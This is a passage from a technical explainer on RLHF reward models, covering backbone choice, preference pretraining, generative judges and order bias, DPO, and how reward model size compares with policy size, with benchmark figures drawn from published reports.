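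A formula that combined five features did better. It used two coding benchmarks, a test of recognizing toxic text, a test of following instructions, and the parameter count. It increased the overlap with the true top five to ten by 18% on average, compared with the best single benchmark. The final formula was fitted to the same 40 models, though, so it would probably do less well on new ones.

A backbone's particular strengths can matter more than its overall quality. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, reward models built from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged mathematics better than 70B Llama-based models did, seemingly because Qwen's instruction-tuned models are themselves strong at mathematics. But Llama 3.1 Instruct was a strong backbone overall in the same experiments. In one series of public reward models from Skywork, the 8B version built from Llama 3.1 scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, while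 the one built from Qwen3-8B scored 78.4. The ranking of model families therefore depends on the training data and the test, so a developer can't rely on a single ranking to choose a backbone.

For *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA tested several starting models for the reward model and chose the largest, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 95.15 on RewardBench. The comparison at 14B is more puzzling. Alibaba's newer Qwen3 models can answer directly or write out their reasoning first, which Alibaba calls thinking mode.

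| Backbone | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 93.22 | 96.93 | 87.72 | 91.62 | 96.63 |
| Qwen3-14B, not thinking | 91.72 | 94.69 | 87.94 | 89.73 | 94.52 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 46.38 | 29.05 | 46.27 | 60.95 | 49.24 |

In thinking mode, the newer model ranked only 29% of the ordinary chat pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. A weak model would score near 50%, so the lower score suggests that a mismatch between thinking mode and the training data distorted the results, as NVIDIA suspected. A scalar reward model also writes no text, so it can't use the reasoning that thinking mode is meant to produce.

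Turning thinking off removed most of the gap but left 1.5 points. NVIDIA attributes this to Alibaba optimizing Qwen3 mainly for mathematics and code, at the expense of general preferences. The category scores don't fit that explanation very well, since Qwen3 was 2.1 points behind on reasoning and slightly ahead on hard chat. A new model with better reasoning isn't necessarily a better backbone, but comparing one pair of models can't establish why.

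### Training on preferences in advance

An instruction-tuned backbone has learned to write answers but may never have compared two of them. Some developers therefore add a stage between ordinary pretraining and the final training on human labels. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Anthropic, 2021) describes an early version that used votes from websites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit. Users there vote on answers and comments, so an answer with more votes can serve as the preferred one. This gave Anthropic many rough preference pairs, and its models then needed fewer careful human comparisons. Bai and colleagues kept the stage for Anthropic's 2022 reward models.

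WorldPM, a 2025 Alibaba project, trained Qwen2.5-72B on about 15 million preference pairs. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* compared the resulting checkpoint with the ordinary Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a reward model backbone. WorldPM was ahead early in training, but the ordinary model overtook it and finished with a score of 95.15, against 94.08. Most of the difference came from hard chat questions, where WorldPM scored 86.40 and the ordinary model 89.69. The extra preference training seems to have given WorldPM only an early advantage, which training on 82,000 good pairs was enough to remove.

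Dou and colleagues' method, POLAR, instead trains a reward model to recognize whether two texts came from the same language model. This task needs no judgement of quality, and a computer can produce the labels automatically from a record of which model wrote each text.

For each training example, they took the beginning of a document and chose two language models at random. The first model wrote two continuations, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and the second wrote one, $B_1$. The reward model takes in the prompt $p$ together with two continuations and outputs one number for how well they match. Its loss is

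$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, A_1, A_2) - r(p, A_1, B_1)\big)$$

The loss is again Bradley-Terry, but the higher score should now go to the continuation with the same author as $A_1$. If one model explains the moon landing twice in short, simple sentences and another writes about command modules, the first model's two texts should match each other better than they match the second model's.

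Recognizing an author is different from recognizing a good answer. The researchers connect the two through a known result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the starting policy, the policy $\pi^*$ that achieves the highest penalized reward satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. A reward therefore corresponds to a difference between two policies, the current one and the one that training should produce. An answer gets a high reward if the target policy is much more likely to produce it than the starting policy is. Dou and colleagues take this as a reason to train a general detector of differences between policies. The formula motivates their method, but it doesn't guarantee that a model trained to recognize authors will measure this ratio.

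The second stage of training uses human preferences. People rank three answers to a prompt, and the best becomes the reference. The reward model then learns to score the second-best answer as closer to the reference than the worst answer is. During reinforcement learning, it compares each of the policy's answers with a good reference answer to the same prompt.

The researchers built versions with 1.8B and 7B parameters, starting from InternLM2.5 models from Shanghai AI Laboratory. They collected 3.6 trillion tokens of text from 184 sources, 78 of which were intermediate checkpoints of a single model. Training the 7B version took 175 hours on 912 GPUs, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, and generating the text took additional compute.

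In a test of agreement with human preferences, POLAR-7B chose correctly on 81.0% of science and mathematics questions, compared with 54.8% for the best ordinary reward model. Averaged over all the tasks, it beat a reward model made from WorldPM-72B by 5.8 points, with about a tenth as many parameters. However, the test suited POLAR because it supplied the top-ranked answer as a reference for choosing the better of the next two. The researchers tried the other reward models with and without the reference in the prompt and reported the better result, but those models had not been trained to use references.

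The reinforcement learning experiments separate the effect of the references from the effect of the extra pretraining. The policy was InternLM3-8B-Instruct, and the numbers are average scores on 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model used | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Ordinary, trained on the same human data | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| With references, no POLAR pretraining | 59.45 | 60.76 |
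| With references and POLAR pretraining | 62.60 | 63.18 |

References added 1.9 points at 1.8B and 1.0 at 7B. Pretraining added another 3.2 and 2.4 points, so it accounts for more of POLAR's advantage over an ordinary reward model than the references do. Access to good answers alone doesn't explain the policy's improvement, because training it to imitate the references directly left its average at 56.44, about where it started.

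POLAR is stronger evidence for preference pretraining than NVIDIA's test of WorldPM, because it measures the effect on the policy. It also uses a different pretraining task, and it needs a reference answer for every training prompt, which a standard scalar reward model doesn't. Those answers cost money to write or collect.

### Does the backbone have to match the policy?

A developer who picks a backbone from a different family than the policy first has to deal with mismatched tokens. Model families have different vocabularies, so the policy might handle "undocked" as one token where the reward model uses two. The policy's token numbers would not match the reward model's vocabulary.

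The solution is to turn the answer back into ordinary text and tokenize it again. For *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA joined the answer to the question and put both in the reward model's conversation format. It removed any reasoning the policy had written out and scored only the final answer. But if the policy didn't finish reasoning, NVIDIA passed the whole unfinished text to the reward model, which usually gave it a low score.

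PPO creates a harder problem because of the value model. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from the reward model's weights, which helped it predict rewards. A reward model can divide text into different tokens from the policy because it only has to produce one number for an answer, but a value model has to make a prediction at each of the policy's tokens. If it divides the text differently, its predictions don't line up with the policy's choices. A developer can avoid this by starting the value model from the policy instead, or by doing without one, as NVIDIA did with GRPO.

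Even among reward models that share the policy's tokenizer, one built from the policy's own checkpoint may work better. The evidence comes from *RewardBench 2*, which trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against 17 reward models. All of them used the policy's tokenizer, because mixing tokenizers was complicated to implement. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Most decent reward models raised that to about 60, the level Ai2 had reached with DPO, even though their accuracy on the paper's own benchmark ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

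Reward models made from Llama 3.1 Instruct were the exception, scoring among the highest on the benchmark but producing much worse policies. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 come from the same pretrained Llama model, so sharing a family and a tokenizer was not enough for good results. Results also dropped when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO, though the starting checkpoint had a larger effect.

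Best-of-n showed no such problem. The researchers used 113 reward models, from many families, to choose among 16 answers from the same Tulu policy. The models' benchmark accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers. The difference may arise because best-of-n draws its answers from a fixed policy, whereas reinforcement learning changes the policy and can move it towards text that the reward model scores inaccurately. The value model may also contribute, if it starts from the mismatched reward model's weights. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

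Dou and colleagues used PPO to train four policies against reward models from several families. The table shows each policy's average gain, in points, across the 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | Backbone family | InternLM3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward-7B | InternLM | +1.3 | +0.7 | 0.0 | -0.2 |
| InternLM2-Reward-20B | InternLM | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
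| Skywork-Reward-8B | Llama | +1.4 | +1.9 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| WorldPM-72B | Qwen | +4.0 | +2.3 | +3.9 | +2.7 |
| POLAR-7B | InternLM | +6.7 | +9.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |

These results show that a reward model can work with PPO even when the policy comes from a different model family. The two InternLM2 reward models helped their own family most, but the Llama-based one helped a Qwen policy slightly more than the Llama policy, the Qwen-based one helped the InternLM policy most, and POLAR helped the Llama policy most. The comparison is rough because some policies had more room to improve than others.

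NVIDIA's results also support this. The company built its reward model from Qwen2.5 and its policies from Qwen3 base models, a later generation of the same model family. Reinforcement learning still raised the 8B thinking policy's score from 71.7 to 89.9 on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

The findings of NVIDIA and RewardBench 2 agree more closely on prompts. NVIDIA found that training the policy on prompts unlike those in the reward model's data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so it reused prompts from that data. RewardBench 2 also reports a drop with mismatched prompts. It recommends applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own checkpoint instead of downloading the finished model. That is sensible for a developer who wants a reward model as large as the policy. A developer who wants a much larger one may have to start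 from a different model, and NVIDIA's experience suggests that this can be worthwhile.

### Values that come with the backbone

Reward models with similar accuracy can still favour different answers, partly because they were built from different models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) tested ten leading open reward models, each built from Llama or Gemma, by having them score every entry in their vocabulary as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work by Christian and other researchers had found that a Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored "Freedom" highest.

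To measure this more systematically, they used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "capability", and communion words concern relationships, such as "family" and "friends". Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The effect size was medium, but the difference extended to the top of the rankings. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

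The same difference appeared in the original language models, before anyone had turned them into reward models. To compare them, the researchers used the link between rewards and policies that also motivates POLAR. If training could turn Gemma into Llama, the reward for each word would depend on the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Very rare words can have enormous ratios, however, so they weighted the logarithm by the average probability:

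$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

where $p$ is the word's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. A word with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5 scores 0.63. A junk word with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a million has a much larger ratio, but its score is only about 0.000007.

By this measure, "Freedom" was the word that most distinguished a small Llama model from a small Gemma model, while "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1B to 70B) with Gemma 2 models (2B to 27B), and the gap generally grew with model size. Choosing a larger model from the same family is therefore unlikely to remove the difference.

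Preference training slowly reduces this difference. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings. On 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In separate runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs, and the source of the pairs mattered little. Reward models made from Qwen favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's, and they still differed from both other families after 100,000 pairs.

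A likely reason is that people labeling ordinary preference data rarely have to choose between love and freedom. Training can therefore reduce the loss a lot without changing how the model scores such answers, so the backbone's leanings remain. If that is right, a standard accuracy test would not reveal them, since it contains the same kinds of comparisons.

These experiments measured scores for very short answers, and the researchers did not test how far the leanings would spread to policies trained on those scores. The figure of 100,000 pairs may also not apply to other reward models, because the experiments used LoRA on small backbones and full fine-tuning might change the original leanings faster. But many reward models train on fewer pairs, including NVIDIA's, which used 82,000, so their developers can't assume that preference training has removed the backbone's values.

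## Can a reward model write a judgement instead of giving a score?

Yes, a generative reward model can write its verdict as text because it keeps the layer that predicts the next token. Its input is a prompt, one or two answers, and instructions for judging them. Developers often call such a model a judge. For the moon prompt, a judge might write only "A", or it might first explain that a six-year-old wouldn't understand "command module" in answer B.

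*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the DeepSeek-GRM judges, distinguishes two ways of scoring. Pairwise judges pick the better of two answers, and pointwise judges grade each answer separately. Some reward models combine the two designs in this report by writing a critique and then producing a number with a scalar head.

### Turning a verdict into a reward

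Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, so if the judge writes only a letter, developers can use the probabilities that its last layer assigns to the letters. Suppose "A" gets 0.72 and "B" gets 0.24, with the rest spread over other tokens. A's share of their combined probability is 0.75, which can serve as its reward.

The probability is less useful after written reasoning, because a judge that has just argued for A will probably give "A" a probability near 1 even if the decision was close. Developers can have the judge write a grade instead. DeepSeek-GRM gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the text.

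Whole-number grades often produce ties. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its smaller models, describes a judge that grades two answers from 1 to 5 and also ranks them on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The ranking breaks ties. If both answers get a 4 and the ranking is 2, which is 1.5 below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, the first answer gains 1.5 points and the second loses 1.5, for final scores of 5.5 and 2.5.

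Developers can also combine several judgements of the same answer. A scalar reward model gives the same text the same score every time, but a judge that samples its words can reason differently on each run. DeepSeek-GRM adds up the grades, so eight runs give a total between 8 and 80. Its average score over several benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one sampled judgement to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Much of this gain only makes up for the randomness of sampling, because the same judge scored 69.9 with a single judgement when it always wrote the most probable token. Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model to recognize sound critiques, and using it to count only the better half of the 32 judgements raised the score to 72.8.

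If a good reference answer exists, the judge can compare the policy's answer with it. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes the training of CompassMax-V3-Thinking, an answer earns 1 if the judge finds it at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise.

### Order bias

Pairwise judges often favour an answer because of its position. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, measured this by swapping the order of the two answers. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other. Its verdict changed with the order on 37.4% of the pairs.

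The usual precaution against order bias is to judge every pair in both orders. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov did this in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) while training policies to write stories, and threw out pairs whose two verdicts cancelled out. Judging both orders doubles the number of judgements, so Whitehouse and colleagues also tried to train the bias away. During training, their J1 judges saw each pair in both orders, and one version earned a reward only if it was right both times. They also trained pointwise judges, which see one answer at a time and so can't have an order bias, although they can give both answers the same grade. The table shows results, in percent, on about 12,700 pairs with known correct answers.

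| Judge | Right in one order | Right in both orders | Verdict flips, or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, pairwise | 54.7 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| J1 8B, pairwise, trained on both orders | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| J1 8B, pairwise, rewarded for consistency | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| J1 8B, pointwise | – | 53.8 | 9.4 |
| J1 70B, pairwise, trained on both orders | 72.9 | 61.2 | 21.9 |
| J1 70B, pointwise | – | 65.0 | 13.7 |

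Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judges do better, but this depends on how one counts undecided pairs. If each flip or tie earns half a point, as a coin toss would on average, the consistency-trained and pointwise 8B judges both score about 58%, and the two 70B judges both score about 72%. Pointwise judging makes verdicts more consistent but not noticeably more accurate.

A reward for consistency can also have no effect. Raychev and colleagues gave correct verdicts an extra point if most of the judge's verdicts were right in both orders. In their setup, this doubled every correct reward in a group, but GRPO cancelled the doubling when it divided by the group's standard deviation.

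### Prompting an existing model

The simplest judge is an existing model with suitable instructions. Lambert reprints a well-known prompt from MT-Bench, an early chatbot benchmark. Under this prompt, the model should act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and ignore the order and length of the answers. It should explain its choice briefly and end with a letter for answer A, answer B or a tie. Lambert adds that developers often set the judge to pick the most probable token every time, so that its ratings vary less.

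General instructions like these leave the judge to decide what matters for each prompt, while a rubric lists specific criteria. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains a model to answer research questions with web searches, each criterion has a weight, and a judge marks it 0, 0.5 or 1. A rubric for the moon prompt might give a weight of 5 to "uses words a six-year-old understands" and 3 to "says how the astronauts got there". An answer marked 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second would have a weighted average of (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 8, or about 0.81.

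Language models can write the rubrics too. In *RankBuffer* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote three to five criteria for each prompt, given seven existing answers in order of quality. The rubrics stayed the same throughout reinforcement learning.

Liu and colleagues tested how much good criteria can help. On hard chat questions, Gemma 2 27B was right 59.1% of the time without criteria, 64.0% with its own criteria, and 68.0% with criteria written by GPT-4o and filtered by the researchers. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own criteria and 1.7 points from the filtered ones. The filter kept only criteria that had led to the correct verdict on the same question, so the gains from filtered criteria are probably larger than a developer could get on new questions.

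A prompted judge needs no preference pairs or training run, so a developer can use any available model, including one much larger than the policy. The largest models can be very good judges without special training. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports that the 671B DeepSeek-V3.2, listed without any reward model training, averaged 86.4 over five benchmarks. The judge the paper introduces averaged 79.4, and Skywork's 8B scalar reward model averaged 76.5.

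### Training a judge

Smaller models usually need training as judges. Raychev and colleagues used pairs of Reddit stories labelled by a 32B judge. An ordinary 4B Qwen3 model agreed with those labels only 60.0% of the time.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how methods moved from prompting to fine-tuning and then to reinforcement learning. The simplest fine-tuning trains the judge to write the correct letter. The loss is the negative log of the probability the judge assigns to that letter, so this is ordinary next-token training on a single token. Raychev and colleagues trained their 32B judge this way on 21,000 story pairs, showing each pair in both orders. They counted the story with more votes as the better one, and the judge's choices matched the votes on 79% of new pairs.

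Fine-tuning a judge to reason requires examples of reasoning. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a 397B Qwen model write judgements, kept those whose verdict matched the preference label, and fine-tuned 4B and 8B judges on 20,000 of them. Liu and colleagues had models write the examples for DeepSeek-GRM, then removed examples with wrong verdicts or questions that were too easy. They told the model the correct verdict in advance for some examples, but it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critique.

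Reinforcement learning can train a judge using only the correct verdict for each pair. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair and receives a reward for each correct verdict. GRPO then makes the reasoning that led to correct verdicts more probable. Whitehouse and colleagues gave 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while DeepSeek-GRM's training used 1 and −1.

J1 trained on 22,000 pairs of answers without human preference labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected answer reached the wrong result. For 17,000 ordinary requests, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version, and that answer became the rejected one. For the moon prompt, the model might write an explanation for an engineering student, which would be a poor answer to the original request. An earlier method, EvalPlanner, used the same pairs but trained with DPO. RM-Bench,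 in the table below, tests whether a judge responds to content without being swayed by differences in style.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, prompted | 69.5 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| EvalPlanner 8B | 83.0 | 68.1 | 30.2 |
| J1 8B | 85.7 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, prompted | 85.4 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| EvalPlanner 70B | 93.8 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
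| J1 70B | 93.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |

After training, the 8B judge matched the prompted 70B judge on RewardBench and beat it on RM-Bench, but fell short of it on the harder JudgeBench pairs. Reinforcement learning clearly beat DPO at 8B. At 70B, the only sizeable difference between the two methods was on JudgeBench, which has just 350 pairs.

Raychev and colleagues found a larger effect on their story pairs. Reinforcement learning raised their 4B judge from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating a 32B model's reasoning raised it only to 64.7%.

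For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning on a much larger judge, the 235B Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. The reward depends on how close the written grades are to the human ones:

$$R = -10\,I - |h_1 - g_1| - |h_2 - g_2| - |p - q|$$

Here $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the judge's grades for the two answers, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the correct grades, $p$ and $q$ are the judge's ranking and the correct ranking, and $I$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. A perfect judgement gets a reward of 0. If the judge gives the first answer a 5 instead of a 4 and ranks the pair 1 instead of 2, with no other errors, the reward is −2. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same 235B model as its judge.

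It's less clear that a trained judge is more accurate than a scalar reward model. Lambert notes that generative reward models tend to trail existing reward models on standard tests. DeepSeek made a relatively fair comparison by building both kinds from Gemma 2 27B with compatible training data. The judge averaged 69.9 and the scalar model 68.6. The scalar model led by 6.9 points on questions with checkable answers, while the judge led by 11.1 points on a broader benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Chen and colleagues' results also depend on the test. Their 8B judge scored 87.2 on RewardBench, where an older 27B scalar model from Skywork scored 93.8, but it led that model 75.7 to 67.3 on RM-Bench.

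### Correct verdicts with poor reasons

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict does not directly reward good reasoning. *Judging the Justification* (2026) explains that two judges with the same accuracy earn the same reward, however different their reasons are. A judge could pick an answer because it is longer, then invent other reasons for the choice.

Chen and colleagues found signs that training a judge on its overall verdict can make its verdicts on single criteria less accurate. Their judge writes several criteria, decides which answer is better on each one, and then gives an overall verdict. After fine-tuning, 72.8% of its overall verdicts and 58.6% of its verdicts on single criteria matched evaluations based on written human feedback. Reinforcement learning on the overall verdict raised the first figure to 74.9% but lowered the second to 54.3%.

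To address this, they trained a separate 4B model to compare two answers on one criterion at a time. This model is not given the judge's overall verdict, and the judge gets extra reward for each criterion on which it agrees with the model. The training also favours text to which the judge would assign a higher probability if it were given a good rubric. Together, these changes raised accuracy to 65.8% on single criteria and 76.7% on overall verdicts. Neither the extra model nor the rubric is needed after training, so running the judge takes no more compute than before.

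Better reasons also seem to help the policy. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) trained the same 30B policy against two 30B judges, one rewarded only for its verdicts and one also rewarded for its reasons. The second judge produced the better policy, with a 7% gain in creative writing. The paper suggests that creative prompts often contain requirements, such as a strict word limit, that a careless judge overlooks.

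### What written reasoning costs

Suppose a prompt and an answer total 500 tokens. A scalar reward model processes them all in one pass. A judge of the same size that writes a 1,000-token judgement processes 1,500 tokens, which takes about three times as much computation. The delay grows by much more than that, because the judge writes its tokens one at a time, each in a separate pass.

Comparing answers in pairs can multiply the computation further. In NVIDIA's training, each step has 128 prompts with 16 answers each. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgements per prompt, or 15,360 per step. NVIDIA instead arranges each prompt's answers in a circle and compares each answer only with the next, which takes 2,048 judgements per step. At 1,000 tokens per judgement, the judge generates about 2 million tokens per step instead of about 15 million. Each answer also appears once in first place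 and once in second, which reduces order bias without extra judgements.

Some judges write less than that. J1's pairwise judges settled at around 500 tokens and its pointwise judges at 300 to 400. But a strict limit can make a judge less accurate. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that a cap of 4,096 tokens lowered its judge's JudgeBench score from 88.3 to 83.7, because it cut off some judgements before the verdict. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) saves tokens by having the judge reason only when it is uncertain.

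Extra judgements can also replace extra parameters. On RewardBench, 32 votes from DeepSeek's 27B judge did about as well as one judgement from a 671B judge. The smaller judge needs far less memory but more computation. DeepSeek's 671B models use only 37B parameters for each token, while 32 runs of a 27B model use a total of 864B, about 23 times as many for judgements of the same length.

Reasoning isn't always worth the extra compute. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that didn't reason were less accurate on a fixed test but usually trained better policies.

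### When the policy is its own reward model

A developer can also use the policy itself as the judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has dropped scalar reward models for tasks that a program can't check. Instead, the policy judges answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it both to judge and to answer. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring robust with few human labels. The judge is therefore as large as the policy, which in this case has up to 1.6 trillion parameters.

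Direct preference optimization (DPO) goes further and removes the separate scoring step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual goal of RLHF, a high average reward after the KL penalty. The penalty compares the policy $\pi$ with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. Now define a policy that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward:

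$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

$Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging shows that the reward is $\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, a relation that also motivates POLAR. Substituting this into the goal leaves $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy.

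Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels out. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

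where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. This is the standard reward model loss, with $\beta$ times the log-ratio in place of the scalar head's output. That quantity is called the implicit reward.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has made the policy 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write answer A, but only 0.61 times as likely to write answer B. The logarithms of these ratios are about 2 and −0.5, so the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.05. The difference of 0.25 corresponds to a 56% chance that a labeler prefers A, and the loss is 0.58. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted chance of preferring either answer in a pair is 50%.

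The implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so the reward model is exactly as large as the policy. Computing the reward also takes a pass through the reference model, which is normally the same size. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this formula can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, apart from a constant for each prompt. The proof doesn't cover what a particular policy has learned, and a small one may still lack the knowledge to judge well.

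DPO originally trained on a fixed set of labelled pairs, so it needed no model to score new answers. In online DPO, which Raychev and colleagues used, the policy keeps generating new pairs of answers and a separate judge picks the better one in each. The developer has to choose a size for that judge, as with a scalar reward model.

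## Why do developers pair reward models and policies of different sizes?

Developers choose the two sizes for different reasons. The policy is the product, so its size depends on how capable it has to be and how much computing power its users can afford. Developers use the reward model only during training, and its size depends on the training budget, which models are already available, and how reliable the scores need to be.

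The resulting pairings vary widely. *Apertus* (2025), a report on two open multilingual models, describes an 8B reward model for policies of 8B and 70B. In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind describes a reward model "an order of magnitude larger than the policy" for open models of 2B, 9B and 27B. The table groups these and other documented pairings by whether the reward model is smaller than, the same size as, or larger than the policy. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the number in brackets is how many they use.

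| Reward model | Source | Year | Policy | Reward model size | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | 2022 | 175B | 6B | Less computation, more stable training |
| Smaller | *Apertus* | 2025 | 70B | 8B | High rank on reward model benchmarks |
| Smaller | *Each Prompt Matters* (CompassMax-V3-Thinking) | 2025 | "hundred-billion-scale" | 8B | Backbone reasons well |
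| Equal | Bai and colleagues | 2022 | 13M to 52B | same as policy | Experiment on size |
| Equal | DeepMind (Sparrow) | 2022 | 70B | 70B | Shared layers save memory |
| Equal | *Llama 2* | 2023 | 70B | 70B | Same knowledge as the policy |
| Equal | *DeepSeek-V4* | 2026 | up to 1.6T | the policy itself | Few human labels needed |
| Larger | Bai and colleagues | 2022 | 13M to 52B | 52B | Experiment on size |
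| Larger | *Gemma 2* | 2024 | 2B, 9B and 27B | about 10 times the policy | None |
| Larger | *Nemotron-Cascade* | 2025 | 8B and 14B | 72B | Copes better with unfamiliar answers |
| Larger | *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 2025 | 31.6B (3.2B) | 235B (22B) | Given for written judgements, not for size |

Few of these reasons explain the size itself. Shopee, the online retailer behind CompassMax, chose a backbone that could reason well, and the Apertus researchers picked a model that ranked highly. Their reward models have 8B parameters because the models they started from did. NVIDIA argues in *Nemotron 3 Nano* that generative reward models generalize better than Bradley-Terry ones and are harder for a policy to exploit, but that would also be a reason to use a small generative model. The clearest arguments about size come from OpenAI, for a small reward model, and from *Nemotron-Cascade*, for a large one.

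Closed laboratories rarely disclose their pairings. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures in the table date from 2022, and even then Hugging Face thought that these companies probably used much larger models in their products. The table is therefore weak evidence of what the developers of the strongest closed models do now. Developers who release their policies sometimes omit details too. *Gemma 2* doesn't give the reward model's parameter count, and it's unclear whether all three policies shared one. A single reward model ten times as large as the 27B policy would have about 270B parameters, roughly 100 times as many as the smallest policy. The RLHF description in the first *Gemma* report (2024) names the Bradley-Terry loss but doesn't give the reward model's size.

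### OpenAI's reasons for choosing 6B

OpenAI used a 6B reward model for InstructGPT. In the paper's appendix, Ouyang and colleagues report that 175B reward models had the potential to reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, which means they might have predicted labelers' choices better. They give two reasons for using 6B. A 175B reward model and value model would have greatly increased the computation PPO needed, and training at 175B was less stable, which made the resulting reward model a worse starting point for the value model.

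The second reason matters because PPO compares each reward with the value model's prediction. Suppose answer A to the moon prompt earns 1.3. If the value model predicted 0.6, the answer did better than expected, so training makes it more likely. If a badly trained value model predicted 2, training would make the same answer less likely. The value model improves during training, but a bad start can push the policy in the wrong direction early on.

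OpenAI copied the value model from the reward model, so the two had to be the same size. A reward model with somewhat unstable training might still have ranked answers well enough to be useful, but a value model that started from it also had to keep learning smoothly while the policy changed.

OpenAI addresses whether the smaller reward model produced worse policies in a single sentence in the appendix. It reports that in preliminary experiments, 6B reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and "led to equally strong PPO models". The appendix gives no figures for this comparison and doesn't specify the baseline, which was presumably policies trained with 175B reward models. This is weak evidence that the smaller reward model didn't make the policies worse, and it concerns the models and methods of 2022.

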